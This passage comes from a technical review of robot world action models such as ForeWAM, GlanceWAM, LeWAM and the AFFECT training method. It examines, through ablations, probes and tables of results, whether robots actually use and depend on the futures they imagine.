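To produce its output, the network has to work out the average future, given the current image and the instruction. One pass therefore already includes a forecast, but a blurred one, like DIAMOND's one-pass frames. Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit to "preparing" the future, not generating it. That is right about the sharp video, but the network has probably computed a rough version of the future by then.

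Extra room to calculate is not enough to explain why the extra positions help. Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise in those positions with learned vectors in one version and zeros in another. Success on altered scenes fell from 87.5% to 59.8% with learned vectors and 65.3% with zeros, and success on held-back tasks fell from 97.2% to about 10% with either. The video model had learned from its original training to turn noise into future frames, and the robot seems to depend on that.

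*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeWAM, a robot that relies on the same kind of features. It adds noise-filled slots for future frames to the current image, runs the video model once, and stores the activations. The action module reads these activations each time it refines the actions. ForeWAM never generates a future frame, so an overseer would have no video to watch, but the robot's actions depend on the part of the network that predicts the future.

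Huang and colleagues also trained the video model to represent what changes when the robot acts. A separate, frozen network compares the current frame with a real later frame and summarises the change as a vector, called a latent action. During training, a few extra positions in ForeWAM's video model learn to predict this vector. The action module can read those positions too. The table gives success on LIBERO-Plus with and without the two additions.

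| Future slots | Latent-action training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 53.6% |
| No | Yes | 54.8% |
| Yes | No | 58.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.7% |

Neither addition helps much alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that the robot needs access to predictions and that the predictions must emphasise what matters for control. Zhou and colleagues got a much larger gain from noise-filled positions without latent actions, reaching 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus. Their larger video model may partly explain this, so it is unclear how far Huang and colleagues' conclusion extends beyond the setup Huang and colleagues used.

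With both additions, ForeWAM scored 97.9% on ordinary LIBERO tasks, against Fast-WAM's 97.6%. These scores are too close to show whether predicting the future at test time helps, but the difference on altered scenes shows that ForeWAM gains from its future slots. Fast-WAM has no such slots, but it may still encode an expected future in its features of the current image, because its training rewarded features that help to predict video. If so, removing the video makes that expectation harder to observe but doesn't remove it.

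A researcher could estimate ForeWAM's expectation by training a probe on the stored activations to predict where an object will be when the chunk ends. They could also subtract the video model's one-pass output from the noise, which leaves roughly E[y | o, l], and decode the result. The decoded picture would be blurrier than a video generated in ten passes, but closer to what the actions depend on. It would still be a proxy, because the action module uses the activations rather than the output.

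### Altering the imagined future

Comparing robots trained with and without video shows whether imagination is useful. To find out whether a particular robot uses what it imagines, a researcher has to change the imagined content while keeping the network fixed, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's map.

Wang and colleagues made several such changes to GlanceWAM. When they replaced the whole lookahead with zeros, success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%, below the 64.4% of the robot that never had one. The robot had evidently come to rely on the lookahead. The drop is less likely to be due only to zeros being an unnatural input, because the team had randomly withheld the lookahead 10% of the time in training. Success also fell, to 61.8%, when the researchers gave the action module a correct lookahead but labeled it as only one frame away. The action module therefore uses both the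 picture and how soon the scene should match it.

They also replaced small patches of the lookahead with the same patches of the current image and measured how much the chosen actions changed. The actions changed most when the replaced patches showed the robot touching something, such as the gripper at the edge of a cabinet door. Across 12 situations, these places partly matched those where the action module's attention was highest, with an average correlation of 0.55.

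This is good evidence that the robot uses the lookahead, and it is more specific than a success rate. But it measures how much the actions changed, not whether the arm moved where the altered picture showed it going. A stricter test would replace the lookahead with a realistic one in which the mug ends up on a different shelf, then check whether the robot reaches for that shelf. If the robot only became clumsy, the experiment would show that it needs a normal-looking lookahead, not that it follows what the lookahead depicts.

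Another test changed only the sharpness of the lookahead. Using one denoising step instead of ten smeared the arm and the object, but success only fell from 71.5% to 71.2%. The robot seems to use the rough layout and ignore fine detail. A person who studies a crisp picture to see exactly how the fingers will grip a cup may therefore be looking at detail the robot doesn't use. On a real robot, GlanceWAM often failed at the final grasp of a 3-centimetre cube, which took up only one or two positions in the compressed frame.

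### Whether imagined success tracks real success

A generated video that influences the robot may still predict the wrong outcome. Small differences in movement determine whether a gripper grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away, but a video model can show a plausible grasp in all three cases. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) proposes a training method, AFFECT, to make video models respond to such differences.

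The researchers added random noise to a robot's actions and recorded both the noise and the resulting video. Let g be a feature of the noise, shifted so that its average is zero, φ(O) a feature of the recorded video, and φ(Ô) the same feature of the generated video. For every pair of features, AFFECT penalises

(E[g(φ(O) − φ(Ô))] / s)²

where s is a fixed scale. Suppose that stronger pushes move a real cube to the right, but the model moves it to the left. Over many videos, the cube's average position could be the same in both, so comparing averages would miss the error. Multiplying by g reveals it, because the position rises with the push in the real videos and falls with it in the generated ones.

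The team tested the result by letting robot policies act inside the video model and having people judge whether each generated video showed success. The table gives, for two video models, the correlation between the policies' success rates in the generated videos and in the real or simulated environment.

| Robot | DreamDojo | DreamDojo with AFFECT | Cosmos3 | Cosmos3 with AFFECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
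| Simulated arm | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Real arm (DROID setup) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Real two-armed robot (ALOHA-2) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

AFFECT helped in all six cases. Without it, imagined success was a poor guide to real success. A correlation of 0.47 means that the imagined rates explain about 22% of the variation in the real ones, compared with 62% at 0.79. Each robot's test covered only four policy checkpoints and two tasks, so the exact values are uncertain. Even when the correlation is high, the videos can be wrong about individual attempts. If three policies succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in reality and 70%, 80% and 90% in the model, the correlation is 1, but most of the imagined successes would be failures in reality.

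Visual quality did not reliably predict these correlations. On the two-armed robot, ordinary DreamDojo had the best score on FVD, a standard measure of how closely generated videos resemble real ones, but its correlation of 0.33 was less than half that of Cosmos3 with AFFECT.

The video models in this test are separate from the policies, so they don't show what a policy predicts. The same is true of the simulator that Chung and colleagues ran alongside their Sokoban agents.

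### Whether better-looking futures lead to better actions

A robot can also generate several imagined futures, score them and carry out the actions that go with the highest-scoring one. The visible picture then influences the action whatever the network's design. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Fast-WAM's, tested this with Cosmos Policy, a world action model that generates actions and a future frame together.

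They took 48 moments from four RoboCasa tasks and sampled 16 candidates at each, where a candidate is an action sequence with its imagined frame. For each candidate, they reset the simulator to that moment, carried out the actions, and let the same policy continue. Choosing a candidate at random would succeed 68.9% of the time. An oracle that always picked a successful candidate when there was one would succeed 79.2% of the time.

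None of the scores they tested on these candidates beat random choice. The model's own value estimate and a vision-language model that judged progress both reached 66.7%, and a measure of similarity to the current image reached 68.8%. At most moments the choice didn't matter, because all 16 candidates succeeded or all failed. If q is the share of successful candidates at a moment with mixed outcomes, the most that a perfect choice can add is

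H = (1/N) Σ (1 − q)

where the sum runs over the mixed moments and N counts all moments. Only 6 of the 48 were mixed, with 17.7% of candidates successful on average, so H = (6/48) × 0.823 ≈ 10.3 points, the whole gap between random choice and the oracle. Six moments are too few to show that the scores are useless. But on 64 new moments spread over whole episodes, the best score reached 51.6%, with random choice at 50.2% and the oracle at 59.4%.

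The team also used scores to choose among four candidates throughout all 24 tasks. Without any choice, the robot succeeded in 65.9% of episodes. Choosing the sharpest frame gave 65.8% or 66.1%, depending on how they measured sharpness, choosing the most attractive gave 65.7%, and choosing the most physically plausible gave 64.3%. The best score, the model's own value estimate, gave 66.8%, which is within the range that a different selection of tasks could produce. Several scores were designed for video but were applied to a single imagined moment, so they might do better with a full video.

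Yuan, Yuan and colleagues can't tell whether the imagined frames failed to show the difference between success and failure, or showed it but the scores didn't reflect it. Across a separate set of 194 decisions, the candidate plans' frames differed by only 0.6% of pixel error on average, so a person comparing them might not see which plan would fail either.

Choosing between imagined futures worked much better in the AFFECT experiments. On simulated pick-and-place tasks, the robot succeeded 46.7% of the time when it chose at random, 60.0% when it used DreamDojo's videos to choose, and 68.3% when it used DreamDojo's videos with AFFECT. The candidates came from five different policy checkpoints, which probably made their outcomes more varied, and the team had trained a network specifically to recognise success. The video model also received the proposed actions as input. Imagined futures can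 therefore help a robot choose if the candidates differ and the videos show those differences.

### What LeWAM leaves out

A world action model can also predict the future without keeping enough information to render it as video. Hegde and colleagues trained LeWAM without a decoder, to predict its own latent states and the robot's actions. This training doesn't push the model to keep scenery that it can't predict and that doesn't affect the task. To test this, Hegde and colleagues added moving distractors to the training images and the tests. In PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, a dot moved along a looping curve and a bar slid along the top edge. In the other tasks, two grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot had to handle, wobbled in the background.

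They then trained linear probes to recover the state of the task and the distractors from the latent states of LeWAM and RecWAM, a comparison model whose latent states come from a network trained to reconstruct the images. The table shows the share of variance the probes explained.

| Task | LeWAM: task | LeWAM: distractors | RecWAM: task | RecWAM: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
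| Lift | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Can | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Square | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

LeWAM's latent states contain about as much information about the task as RecWAM's (less in Lift, but clearly more in PushT), but the linear probes recovered almost nothing about the distractors. In Lift and Can, the probe's predictions still correlated weakly (0.16–0.20) with the distractors' true positions, and a nonlinear probe might recover more.

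If LeWAM's latent state contains no information about the dot's position, a post-hoc decoder could only smear the dot, omit it or draw it in a position that may be wrong, as with the brown wall in the cart example. None of these pictures would mean that LeWAM predicts the dot will vanish or jump.
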